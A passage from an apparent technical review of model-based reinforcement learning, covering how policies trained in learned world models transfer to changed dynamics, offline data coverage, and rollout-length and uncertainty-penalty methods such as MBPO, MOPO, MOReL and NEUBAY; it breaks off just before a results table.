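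The paper describes DALI's result from images as a 96% improvement over DreamerV3 without this summary, but that baseline scored only about 0.14. The paper also suggests that networks given the true values overfit to the training range, which is plausible because a network trained only on gravity values up to 14.7 has not learned how to treat an input of 19.6. A weakness of DALI's summary is that it did not separate string length from gravity. When the researchers changed its most influential number, the imagined ball swung as if the string were shorter *and* gravity stronger.

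Recent experience can also help a frozen model without a special summary. *Scaling to Adapt* tested a model on a simulated point that moves under force, using two force strengths missing from its training. The model's accuracy at identifying the correct next image rose, but only from 11.7% with no recent transitions to 32.9% with 256.

Some apparent changes in physics come only from how the state is described. *Before We Adapt* (2026) trained models in one of four rooms and tested them in the others. When the input was the agent's position and direction, prediction errors rose in the unseen rooms, especially far outside the coordinates seen in training. A step forward works the same way in every room, but a model that uses absolute positions has to learn that. Describing positions relative to nearby walls might remove part of the problem before training.

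### Altered dreams

All of these methods vary the physics in some deliberate way. In *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi instead made the imagined trajectories strange, on the theory that human dreams help people to generalise because they are unrealistic. They used four Procgen games under the usual protocol of 200 training levels. They altered about one state in each 16-step rollout, in one of three ways:

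- They replaced about half of the state's components with random ones.
- They adjusted the state until its image strongly activated the network that reads images, which produces hallucinated patterns.
- They adjusted the state to change the critic's estimate of its value as much as possible, which can make a goal or an obstacle appear or vanish.

The policies had already been trained in the real games. In CoinRun and CaveFlyer, where rewards are rare, further training on altered imagined rollouts improved scores about twice as much as retraining on the recorded experience. In Chaser and Plunder, where rewards are frequent, training on imagined rollouts helped little and sometimes made the agent forget what it had learned.

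Most of the benefit came from where the imagined trajectories began, and the alterations added very little. Ordinary rollouts from randomly generated states did almost as well as the altered ones, and better than rollouts from recorded states. IMAC's curriculum also suggests that starting states matter, although it chooses among recorded ones. Random starts let the agent practise in situations that no recording contains, but those situations may be impossible in the real game, or the model may predict them incorrectly.

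### From two boxes to four

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) trained a model called Agima on expert solutions to two-box puzzles and tested it on four-box ones. Agima proposes a move, generates an image of the result, and uses that image to choose its next move. When it was given a real image of the board after every five moves, it solved 40% of the four-box puzzles. A version trained to output only actions solved 2%.

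The study included similar tests in three other environments. The Pacman and maze tests used larger grids than in training. In PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped object onto a target, the object started farther from the centre. Each cell below gives Agima's success rate, followed by that of the action-only version.

| Real image arrives | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
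| Every 3 moves | 53 / 10 | 38 / 25 | 59 / 54 | 24 / 12 |
| Every 5 moves | 40 / 2 | 37 / 1 | 40 / 23 | 18 / 1 |
| Every 10 moves | 15 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 21 / 2 | 9 / 1 |
| Never after the start | 19 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 3 |

Averaged over the four environments, imagination helped most when real images arrived every five moves, although in Sokoban it helped slightly more when they arrived every three. With no real images after the start, Agima's advantage shrank to 19 points in Sokoban, 6 in Pacman and 3 in the maze, and disappeared in PushT. The underlying model also mattered, since an action-only model built on Qwen3-VL-8B solved 85% of the mazes with an image every three moves, far more than Agima.

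The researchers then replaced Agima's imagined images with real images of what its proposed moves would produce. In Sokoban, this raised its success rate from 40% to only 43%, so its predictions were nearly good enough for four boxes, and most of its failures came from choosing the wrong moves. In Pacman, real images raised the success rate from 37% to 81%, so prediction errors were a much larger problem there. One likely reason is that an extra box in Sokoban moves by the same rule as the first two, while the ghost in Pacman moves after every player move, and a small error about its position can ruin the rest of the plan.

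These results are indirect evidence about training in imagination. Agima imagines while it acts, and it learned both its moves and its predictions from expert solutions. A policy trained on rollouts from a frozen model must instead learn its moves from the model's predictions, including any errors. However, the Sokoban result suggests that a world model fitted to easy puzzles can be accurate enough to use on harder ones with the same rules, at least over a few moves.

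A later stage of the study used reinforcement learning on three-box puzzles. Agima planned in imagination, but each reward depended on whether its chosen moves solved the real puzzle. The action-only version went from solving almost none of the training puzzles to solving about 15%, but stayed near zero on held-out sets designed to contain traps. The versions that imagined improved on both, including on four-box puzzles. The version trained to compare whole plans also learned to imagine a second plan only when it judged that the first would fail. By the end of training, that judgement was correct at least 95% of the time.

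### New goals

MuZero failed most new robot-arm tasks before practising them, partly because it had no information about their rewards. Retraining in imagination avoids this problem if the designer can supply the new reward. Suppose a model trained on a robot arm predicts that a certain push will move a block 3 cm to the left. If the old task's reward was 1 per centimetre moved to the right, the push scores −3. If the new task rewards movement to the left at the same rate, the push scores 3. The predicted movement is equally useful for both tasks, but the old reward predictor is wrong about nearly every push in the new task.

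The old critic is also wrong, because it estimates future rewards under the old goal. The agent therefore keeps the dynamics model, discards the reward predictor and the critic, and trains a new policy on imagined trajectories scored with the new reward. If an exact formula gives the new reward, only the transition error remains in the simulation lemma.

Plan2Explore, which Ramanan Sekar and colleagues introduced in 2020, prepares for new goals by learning the dynamics before any goal is known. While the agent gathers data, its only reward is the disagreement among the predictions of a group of models, so it seeks out situations it can't yet predict. Once given a goal, it labels its stored experience with the new reward, learns to predict that reward, and trains a policy in imagination without acting in the environment again.

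GenRL accepts a goal described in text or shown in a video. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, explain that GenRL aligns the world model's internal states with those of a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text. The agent can then turn a description such as "walk forwards" into a sequence of target states, and reward imagined trajectories that resemble that sequence. Learning a new task this way requires no new data.

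A reward based on resemblance gives the policy a new way to exploit the world model. Chen and Zhu distinguish errors in appearance, such as a blurred texture, from errors in dynamics, such as a glass that shatters before anything hits it. A trajectory with an error in dynamics can still closely resemble the description, so the policy may earn a high reward for an outcome that its actions couldn't cause in reality.

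The learned dynamics don't always carry over to a new task either. As with MuZero, the model may be inaccurate away from the old task's data or leave out objects the old task never used. Plan2Explore and GenRL address these problems with broader data and models trained to predict more than reward, but both assume the physics stays the same. If the robot must pursue a new goal on a slippery floor, it also needs one of the earlier methods for changed physics.

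### What each method needs to know in advance

| Method | Needed before training | Needed at test time |
|---|---|---|
| AugWM | Recordings from one setting, and a family of distortions that includes the change | Some movement from which to estimate the distortion |
| MAPLE | Recordings from one setting, and a group of models of which at least one is close to the truth | A history of states and actions |
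| Contextual world model | Experience across a range of settings, with the value of the property for each | The current value of the property |
| DALI | Experience across a range of settings | A short history of observations and actions |
| Altered dreams | No information about the variation | Nothing |
| Agima | Expert solutions to easier versions of the task | A real image every few moves |
| Plan2Explore and GenRL | Broad experience under the same physics | The new goal, and time to train again |

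Methods that can learn from less varied data tend to need a more accurate guess about how conditions will change. AugWM can work with recordings from one floor if a slippery floor mainly makes each push less effective. But if the robot's feet slide sideways, scaling a forward movement won't reproduce that. A contextual model doesn't need such a guess, but someone has to record the robot on several floors and measure the friction of each. DALI doesn't need the friction measurements, but it still needs data from several floors.

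Altering the imagined trajectories requires no guess, but it added almost no benefit. None of these methods handles a change like a door that suddenly needs two keys well. The change isn't a scaling or a new value of a measured property, and models fitted to recordings in which one key always worked will all predict that one key opens the door.

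## Experiments that change what the data covers

Training data can lack states and actions within an environment, or it can lack whole environments. Most experiments on coverage deal with the first kind of gap. They show that an agent trained offline often fails even in the environment its recordings came from, and that exploratory recordings or a little real practice prevent much of the failure. In the clearest experiment on missing environments, recording more in the environments the model predicted worst improved most results just outside the training range, but the agent also had to explore each environment well.

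### The same data, three learners

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested whether data that is enough for one agent is enough for another. They trained DreamerV3 on 31 simulated tasks, including walking robots, robot arms and small arcade games, in three ways:

- The Active agent collected its own data over 1 million steps, as DreamerV3 normally does.
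- The Passive agent had all of the Active agent's recordings from the start and collected nothing.
- The Tandem agent also collected nothing, but trained on exactly the same batches of data as the Active agent, in the same order.

The Passive and Tandem agents started from different random network weights than the Active agent, and this difference mattered a great deal. Both offline agents did worse than the Active agent on many tasks, and the Tandem agent usually did worst. The offline agents' world models also made much larger errors on the agents' own test episodes. In image classification, different starting weights rarely matter, because two networks trained on the same pictures usually end up about equally accurate.

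On some tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run, the Passive agent learned faster at first because it had all the data, including successful episodes, from the start. Its later results were less stable.

All the tests took place in the environment where the data was recorded, so they measured only how much performance dropped from imagination to that environment. An agent that fails in that environment has little useful behaviour to transfer to a new variation.

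### How an offline agent gets lost

In one task, the agent moves a small ball through a maze from the top left to a goal at the bottom right. Only the Active agent reached the goal. Chen and colleagues divided the maze into cells and counted how often the cells along each agent's final path appeared in the recordings. The median count was 650 for the Active agent, 54.5 for the Passive agent and 37 for the Tandem agent. All three had learned from the same recordings, but the Passive and Tandem agents' policies led them to places that the recordings rarely covered.

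If the world model wrongly predicts a shortcut through a wall, the Active agent soon runs into the wall and records the failure, but an offline agent keeps practising the shortcut in imagination. The Active agent's recordings correct the errors that its own policy exploited. A policy that starts from different weights may exploit other errors that the recordings don't correct.

The critics' predictions fit this explanation. Throughout training, the offline agents' critics predicted high returns from the start of an episode even when the real returns were low. This measure is rough, however, since even the Active agent's critic was wrong by more than the true return in a task where a robot arm picks up and places an object.

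The maze results also show that the offline agents' policies went wrong before their world models did. Just before the agents entered unfamiliar areas, the models were still predicting well, but the agents were already moving in the wrong direction. Once the ball was in an unfamiliar area, model errors made the agents' actions worse, because a Dreamer policy chooses its actions from the model's compressed state. At one point, the Passive agent's model reconstructed the ball near the goal when it was far away. An inaccurate state leads to a bad action, which often leads to a less familiar state.

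### Sharing the successful agent's model

Chen and colleagues tested whether the offline agents had simply learned worse world models by giving them the Active agent's model. One version of the Tandem agent used an exact copy of the Active agent's world model at every training step. One version of the Passive agent trained entirely in the Active agent's final, frozen model.

Performance still suffered, and how much depended on the task. With the copied model, the Tandem agent nearly matched the Active agent at making a one-legged robot hop, but remained far behind with the four-legged robot. The Passive agent did not get a comparable benefit from the frozen final model. A worse model is therefore not the only reason offline agents fail.

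Errors in the shared model could still have done harm. The Active agent had corrected that model along its own paths, but a different policy could still encounter errors elsewhere. Such an error stays in a frozen model for as long as the policy trains, whereas the next update may remove it from a model that is still changing. This may be why copying the model at every step helped more than freezing the final one.

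The frozen version is the closest of these experiments to training purely in imagination, and its result is discouraging. A world model that has supported one successful policy can still mislead the next policy trained in it, so one good policy isn't enough to validate the model.

### Expert recordings

Chen and colleagues approximated expert recordings with the second half of the Active agent's recordings, which consisted mainly of high-reward episodes. Passive agents trained on this half alone did even worse than those trained on all the data, and their models' errors tended to grow during training. A random sample of the same size from the whole set worked better, so the smaller amount of data doesn't explain the failure.

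The maze was an exception, but it supports the same explanation. The first half of the recordings eventually worked better there than the mixed sample. The Active agent had solved the maze by the midpoint, so the second half mostly repeated one route, and including it probably made the data less varied.

An expert seldom makes mistakes, so its recordings show little of what happens after one. They also may not show what each action does. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) trained a world model on expert data from a simple environment with four connected rooms. With little data, the model largely ignored the action it was given and predicted the result of whatever the expert would most likely have done. A policy can't learn to choose between actions in such a model, because they all appear to have the same result. With much more data of the same kind,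 the model responded to actions almost perfectly. Expert data can therefore be enough in a small environment, but training may require a lot of it.

In *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), training a world model on a real robot's autonomous play instead of human demonstrations mainly improved its predictions of events that successful demonstrations rarely contain. The study used six hours of each kind of data, and during play the robot followed varied instructions from a vision-language model. The study measured error by how different the predicted video looked from the real one. For successful grasps, the two models were almost equal, at 0.084 with demonstrations and 0.082 with play. With play, the error fell from 0.080 to 0.066 for missed grasps and from 0.090 to 0.077 for sliding objects.

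Counting the states in a dataset can overstate its coverage, because a world model has to predict the movements between states. *PlayPolicy* (2026) compared two policies that generated play data by rotating a simulated object. One policy covered 84% of the possible transitions between orientations and the other covered 55%, although the first reached only 11 percentage points more of the possible orientations.

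### Exploratory recordings

Chen and colleagues also collected data with Plan2Explore, which rewards disagreement between models. In the maze, this data covered the space much more evenly than data from an agent pursuing the goal. Passive agents trained on exploratory data generally did better than the Active agents that had collected it, and on some tasks they matched an Active agent that had pursued the task from the start.

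Pure exploration worked badly on hard tasks. When the four-legged robot had to run using camera images, or the robot arm had to pick up and place an object, agents with only exploratory data scored far below those with task data. Aimless movement rarely produces anything close to running, so most of the recordings contained little information about how to earn rewards.

*Expert-Play Contouring Control* (2026) found a similar need for both kinds of data in robots that plan with a world model to work faster than their human demonstrators. The robots succeeded in 15% of attempts on average with a model trained only on expert data, and in 63% with a model trained on the best play data. But when they used a play-trained model and had only an image of the final goal, instead of an expert's path to follow, they succeeded in 1.3%.

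A compromise is to reward the data-collecting agent for both the task and exploration:

r = w_task × r_task + w_expl × r_disagreement,

where the two weights add up to 1. Of the settings that Chen and colleagues tried, an exploration weight of 0.5 was best for the running robot and 0.9 was best for the maze and the pick-and-place task. The right weight therefore has to be found for each task, which itself takes trials in the real environment.

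### A little real practice

The other remedy is to let the offline agent collect some of its own data. In one experiment, the Passive agent acted in the environment for 2,000 steps out of every 20,000, adding 10% to its data. This largely restored its performance to the Active agent's level. Adding 1% was unreliable and sometimes worse than adding nothing. Scores tended to rise after each addition and then fall, possibly because the model overfitted to the old recordings between additions.

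Since some tasks need more practice than others, Chen and colleagues also tested an automatic trigger. The agent collected another 2,000 steps whenever the world model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, was more than 1.35 times as high on the agent's new trajectories as on recorded ones. This performed similarly to the fixed schedule while adding only 5.67% more data on average. The increase ranged from nothing in two tasks to 20% in one where a two-jointed arm had to reach a small target.

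The 5.67% figure excludes the real interaction used for the checks. The agent played four test episodes every 5,000 steps, or 800 episodes over a full run. In the maze, where an episode lasts 500 steps, the checks used 400,000 steps of real interaction to determine when to collect fewer than 50,000 steps of data. Chen and colleagues note that checking less often would reduce this number, but the method needs some checks.

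The trigger can also miss failures. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, one Passive agent played poorly even though its model's loss was low. A car probably hit the player and sent it back to the familiar starting point before large errors could build up. The ratio might also reveal that a floor has become slippery, but only after the robot has walked on it. So the trigger can help decide when to collect more data, but it can't show in advance that a policy will transfer.

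### Recordings from a broader policy

Recordings often come from a trained policy, and training that policy for longer can narrow what they cover. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, studied robot policies that learn by imitating demonstrations. In simulation, later versions became more reliable from easy starting positions but no longer succeeded at all from some hard ones.

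They used a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block to test what this does to a world model. They trained two models on the same human demonstrations, and added to each a different set of 200 recordings of a policy in action, including its failures. One model's recordings came from the policy after 46 rounds of training, and the other's came from the final version, after 200 rounds. They tested both models on 100 recordings from versions between those two.

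The model with recordings from the earlier policy predicted the test videos better. Its image quality was 27.9 decibels over the first four frames, compared with 26.8 for the other model, or roughly a fifth less squared pixel error. The advantage was the same size over the next four frames, which each model predicted from its own output. In two simulated tasks with 1,000 recordings from each policy, the advantage was much smaller, about 1% and 2.5% less error two steps ahead.

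This modestly supports choosing a broader policy to collect data. On the real robot, the earlier policy was also more successful by 10 percentage points, so the two policies differed in more than breadth. The study varied the states and actions recorded within one environment, and Sun and colleagues did not train a policy in either model. Better predictions should help a policy trained in a world model, but the shared-model experiment shows that they don't guarantee good behaviour.

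### Exploring where the agent can recover

A cautious policy can also leave gaps in its data by avoiding the states its model can't predict, so the model never learns to predict them. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with RECON, a method for agents that imitate an expert. RECON adds a second policy that explores for 150 steps of a 500-step episode. This policy earns extra reward for reaching uncertain states from which the world model predicts the main policy could return to expert-like behaviour. Rewarding uncertainty alone gave worse results later in training, most clearly in a walking task and a maze.

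RECON's main policy was then tested under disturbances absent from its training, including noisy or delayed actions and altered dynamics. CMIL, the comparison method, trains its main policy with the same objective but has no explorer. With delayed actions, RECON succeeded in 100% of trials in a maze and 85% at closing a tap, compared with 30% and 5% for CMIL. Much of that gain may come from general competence, because RECON was also far better at both tasks without any disturbance.

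The comparison is fairer on a hopping robot, where the two methods scored almost the same without disturbances (909 for RECON and 906 for CMIL). With delayed actions, RECON scored 596 and CMIL 409. However, RECON did worse than CMIL in several of the disturbed robot-arm tests.

The hopping result suggests that better coverage of states within one environment can help when the environment changes. A delayed action pushes the robot off its usual path, so recordings of nearby states are useful even if none includes a delay. They would probably be less useful if the change altered what happens on the usual path, for example if a door now needed two keys.

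### Choosing which environments to record

Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, varied the environments directly. In their setup, a designer can adjust an environment, for example by making the ground steeper, and must choose which settings to record before knowing the agent's task. They call their method WAKER (Weighted Acquisition of Knowledge across Environments for Robustness).

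WAKER aims to keep regret low in the worst environment. Regret here is the best return possible in an environment minus the return of the policy that looks best in the world model. By applying the simulation lemma once to each of these two policies, Rigter and colleagues show that, with rewards between 0 and 1,

regret ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² × (E₁ + E₂),

where E₁ and E₂ are the model's average transition errors along the two policies' imagined paths. Nobody knows those paths before the task is chosen. But neither error can exceed E_max, the highest average error that any policy could encounter in that environment's part of the model. The regret is therefore at most

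4γ/(1 − γ)² × E_max,

whatever the task. Across a whole set of environments, the worst regret is limited by the largest value of E_max. Improving the model in easy environments doesn't lower this limit if one hard environment remains badly modelled.

The limit is as loose a forecast as others of its kind. With γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 360 and the maximum return is 10, so the limit is informative only if E_max is below about 0.028. It also covers only environments in the designer's set. It is useful for choosing where to collect data next.

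Measuring E_max would require knowing the true dynamics, so WAKER estimates the error in each environment from how much 10 learned models disagree when an exploring policy runs in imagination from recorded states. In 20% of episodes it picks an environment at random, so that it eventually tries them all. In the other 80% it favours environments with high estimated error. In the better of its two versions, an environment whose estimate is one standard deviation above average is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as an average one. The exploring policy then acts in the chosen environment, and the new recordings update the model. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) instead always returns to the environment with the largest estimated error.

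Once the task is known, the agent trains a policy for it in imagination, as in Plan2Explore, without collecting more data. The results therefore come from behaviour learned only in a world model.

Rigter and colleagues compared WAKER with choosing environments uniformly at random in Clean Up, a set of environments where the agent pushes up to four coloured blocks to matching places in arenas of different sizes. Over 100 random arenas from the training range, agents put 97% of blocks in the right place with WAKER and 93% with uniform choice. In the worst 10 runs, the figures were 71% and 40%. The model trained with uniform choice was good enough for most arenas but not for the hardest ones, which had more space and more blocks.

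### Results outside the training range

The tests outside the training range used one more block than the agent had seen, hills packed 25% more closely than any in training, or stairs. The experiments also compared random actions with Plan2Explore within each environment, so they show the effects of environment coverage and state coverage separately. The table gives averages over several tasks. The two Clean Up rows show the share of blocks placed correctly, and the other rows show returns.

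| Test | Random actions, uniform choice | Random actions, WAKER | Plan2Explore, uniform choice | Plan2Explore, WAKER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, extra block | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Clean Up with a car, extra block | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Walking robot, steeper hills | 401 | 448 | 603 | 660 |
| Walking robot, stairs | 415 | 451 | 623 | 666 |
| Hopping robot, steeper hills | 20 | 22 | 260 | 322 |
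| Hopping robot, stairs | 35 | 34 | 404 | 398 |

In every row, better exploration within each environment helped more than a better choice of environments. With random actions, the hopping robot learned almost nothing useful, and choosing its terrain more carefully made no real difference. When Plan2Explore chose the actions instead, using WAKER to choose the environments improved every result except the hopping robot's on stairs. Collecting data from many environments is therefore of limited use if the agent sees only a small part of each.

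Transfer was still far from complete. On the task of sorting blocks by colour, WAKER's agents placed 50% of the blocks correctly when there was one more block than in training, considerably below the 71% from their worst 10 runs inside the training range. The 71% is a better reference point than the 97% average for that range. The average includes arenas with few blocks or none, and an empty arena counts as a complete success.

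Much of WAKER's advantage outside the training range seems to come from training more on the hardest environments within it. Rigter and colleagues also tested a schedule that used the hardest environments, as chosen by an expert, 80% of the time. With an extra block, this schedule scored 0.52 to WAKER's 0.53, and on steeper hills the walking robot did slightly better with the schedule, at 674 to 660. But in the worst runs inside the training range, the schedule sorted only 48% of blocks correctly, compared with WAKER's 71%. Using only the single hardest environment reduced that figure to 24%. WAKER found the difficult environments without an expert and kept enough variety to do well in the others.

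WAKER needs an environment with adjustable settings, so it can't be used with a fixed set of recordings. It can choose only among the settings that the designer provides, and its disagreement measure can't reveal what the designer left out. If none of the environments has stairs, WAKER will never estimate the model's error on stairs, and the extra data it collects may or may not reduce that error.

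## Experiments on rollout length and on handling uncertainty

When no new recordings can be collected, a designer can still choose how long each imagined trajectory runs and what happens when it reaches a situation the recordings don't cover. For several years, the standard advice was to keep rollouts short and make the agent avoid situations where the model is uncertain. More recent experiments show that short rollouts cause their own failure, and that an agent can learn from rollouts of several hundred steps without being penalized for uncertainty. Caution still works better when the recordings cover a narrow range of situations. Almost all of these experiments test the agent on the same task as in the recordings, so we can only infer what they imply for new variations.

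### Short rollouts from real states

If every imagined trajectory starts at the beginning of an episode, practising what happens at step 300 takes 300 predictions in a row, each based on the one before. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, avoided this with branched rollouts. Their method, MBPO, picks a random state that the agent has visited in the real environment and runs the model for only a few steps from there, so a rollout from a recorded step 300 reaches step 305 with five predictions.

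"When to Trust Your Model", the paper that introduced MBPO, compared several rollout lengths on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The best schedule raised the length from 1 to 15 steps during training, but keeping it at a single step retained much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but policies trained on them did worse, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. With short rollouts, the policy's returns in the model closely tracked its returns in the real environment, so there was little sign that the policy was exploiting the model's errors. However, MBPO kept updating its model with new real data instead of freezing it.

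Janner and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the real return can fall below the return estimated from branched rollouts of k steps. It simplifies to

2r_max × [γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m/(1 − γ)],

where r_max is the largest reward, ε_π is the largest difference between the current policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's transition error under the current policy. Adding a step shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total falls only while γ^k ε_π is greater than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 69 steps if the model's error is 0.05, but 11 steps if it is 0.09. If the error is 0.1 or more, the formula recommends not using the model at all.

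An earlier version of the limit used a worst-case value for the model's error under a new policy, and the best rollout length was then always zero steps. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how quickly the error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. The error grew more slowly when the model was trained on more data, which justified using the model for a few steps. Neither version of the limit includes errors in the critic, although a short rollout depends heavily on the critic's estimate of the return after the rollout ends.

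### Penalties and dead ends

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapted MBPO to fixed recordings. They kept the short rollouts but replaced the predicted reward r(s, a) with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u(s, a) estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

If u is never smaller than the true error, a large enough λ guarantees that a policy's real return is at least its penalised return in the model. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted return from any state is at most 100, or 99 after one more step of discounting, so λ = 99 is enough. This penalty is harsh, because an estimated transition error of 0.01 subtracts 0.99, nearly the largest reward the agent can earn in a step.

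In practice, Yu and colleagues tuned λ and estimated u from a group of models, each of which predicts the next state and how much it might vary, as a standard deviation. They set u to the largest of these standard deviations. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. All the models could predict little variation and still be wrong, for example about what is behind a door that nobody opened in the training data.

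The penalty did help on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Over 12 datasets from three simulated robots, MOPO averaged 36.7 and MBPO, which lacks the penalty, averaged 23.5. MOPO scored higher on all but one dataset.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) used a strict boundary instead of a gradual penalty. It classes each state-action pair as known or unknown, depending on whether the model's accuracy there can be guaranteed. An unknown pair sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and which gives a reward of −κ at every step. As with MOPO, a policy's return in this pessimistic model is approximately a lower bound on its real return.

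The upper bound on MOReL's loss depends partly on how soon the best real policy would enter unfamiliar situations. If it does so at step T, the corresponding term is proportional to γ^T, which for γ = 0.99 is 0.90 at T = 10 and 0.13 at T = 200. More recordings of familiar situations shrink the other terms but leave this one unchanged.

The two methods differ most when a short unfamiliar region separates two familiar ones. MOPO's policy can cross it, incurring the penalty for a few steps, as Yu and colleagues point out, while MOReL's policy would end up in HALT. But MOReL never needs a critic to estimate the value of states outside the familiar regions. Ni and colleagues give this as the reason MOReL could use rollouts of up to 500 steps, when MOPO typically used 1 to 5. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also identifies early termination as the feature that distinguishes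 MOReL from MOPO.

Stopping a rollout can therefore be enough to make an agent cautious, depending on the value assigned to the last state. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that ending a rollout at the edge of the data, with no further reward, is equivalent to planning in a model like MOReL's where the HALT state has a value of zero. That value discourages the agent from reaching the edge only if it could otherwise expect a positive return. If every step had a negative reward, the agent would have reason to seek the edge, which MOReL's negative reward for HALT is meant to prevent.

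Some agents still penalise uncertainty, including some that plan while acting. For example, *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes an agent that plans three steps ahead and penalises uncertainty.

### The states that short rollouts never train

If model errors were the only problem, these methods should work best with a perfect model. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and leaving everything else unchanged. Every penalty based on model uncertainty then falls to zero, so all the methods that rely on such a penalty become the same method, which failed on most of the datasets.

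The cause lies in how the critic learns. In these methods, the critic estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s, and updates it by

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

where s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the policy would take there. The update changes the value of s but only reads the value of s′. Suppose the recordings cover positions 0 to 10 on a line, the agent moves at most one position per step, and rollouts last five steps. An agent starting from 10 can reach position 15, but only on the last step, so no imagined trajectory ever continues from there. The critic uses the value of position 15 without ever correcting it. Sims and colleagues call such a state *edge-of-reach*. Position 14 doesn't have this problem, because a rollout can reach it on step four and then try an action from it.

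Suppose the critic values position 15 at 50, when its true value is 0. The update gives position 14 a value of 49.5 and position 13 a value of 49, so the policy learns to move toward position 15. More rollouts then end there, but none of them shows what happens next. One network estimates all the values, so raising the values of nearby positions can also raise its estimate for position 15, and the error can keep growing.

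The table shows scores for some of the D4RL datasets. MOBILE was a leading method with an uncertainty penalty. Sims and colleagues propose RAVL as the remedy.

| Recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
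| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

Perfect dynamics cut MOBILE's score by at least 84% on five of the nine datasets tested. HalfCheetah was mostly unaffected, so the severity of the problem varies. The test is more a diagnosis than a realistic situation, since a designer with a perfect model could run every rollout to the end of the episode. But it shows that model error can't fully explain the failures that penalties were meant to prevent.

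A smaller experiment identified the untrained, edge-of-reach states as the cause. An agent moved a point around a plane in a 30-step task, training on 10-step rollouts that used the true dynamics. It eventually learned to move toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. When the researchers supplied the correct values for edge-of-reach states alone, the agent learned the task, even though these were only 0.4% of the states used in training.

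In training without any penalty on one Walker2d dataset, the critic's estimates grew so large that the model would have had to predict rewards of about 100 million to justify them. The model's predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones, whereas model exploitation would have inflated them.

RAVL trains several critics and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state. The critics tend to agree about states they have been trained on and disagree about edge-of-reach states, so taking the minimum mostly lowers the values of edge-of-reach states. RAVL is still conservative, but about unreliable values instead of unreliable predictions. Sims and colleagues found that the older penalties were correlated with RAVL's, probably because the model is also less certain far from the data, so the older penalties may have worked largely by accident.

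They note that learned models are highly accurate on the main D4RL tasks, so untrained values are the main problem there. A model may be much less accurate on a new task variation, so correcting the values alone might not be enough.

### Longer rollouts without a penalty

NEUBAY, the method of Ni and colleagues, uses longer model rollouts to reduce the effect of untrained values. In a rollout of H steps, discounting multiplies the critic's estimate for the last state by γ^H. For γ = 0.99, this weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. If the critic overestimates the last state's value by 100, the estimated return at the start is too high by 95, 53 or 0.6, respectively.

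Training works as follows:

1. Fit 100 models to the same recordings. They should agree where the data is plentiful and differ where it leaves the answer open.
2. Choose one of the models at random and keep it for the whole rollout.
3. Choose a random point in a recorded episode and give the policy everything that happened up to then. The policy has a memory, so it can use this history to work out which model it is in.
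4. Let the policy act in the chosen model until the episode ends or the 100 models disagree too much about the next step. The limit is the largest disagreement on any state and action in the recordings.
5. If disagreement ended the rollout, use the critic's ordinary estimate for the last state, with no penalty.

Training therefore exposes the policy to many possible versions of the environment and optimises its average performance across them. MAPLE also trained a policy with memory in an ensemble of models, but it used short rollouts and penalised uncertainty.

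Keeping the same model for a whole rollout matters for learning to adapt, because the policy can try an uncertain action once and learn what that action will do later in the rollout. MBPO draws a new model at every step, so the policy can't use earlier steps to infer which model comes next.

Long rollouts also needed a more stable model. Ni and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a fixed size. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so predictions can drift at most in proportion to the number of steps. In a HalfCheetah test, predictions without layer normalisation diverged after about 10 steps.

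Earlier methods also stopped rollouts where the model was uncertain. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies MBPO in this way, but according to Ni and colleagues it also limited rollouts to 10 steps. IMAC's variable-length rollouts had a maximum of 22 steps. NEUBAY's only fixed limit is the length of the episode. In 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of its rollout lengths was between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest rollouts ran for 256 to 1,000.

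NEUBAY's scores depended heavily on the threshold for stopping a rollout. The table gives its average scores with the threshold set at the largest disagreement in the recordings or at a lower percentile. NeoRL is a second benchmark with the same three robots but narrower recordings.

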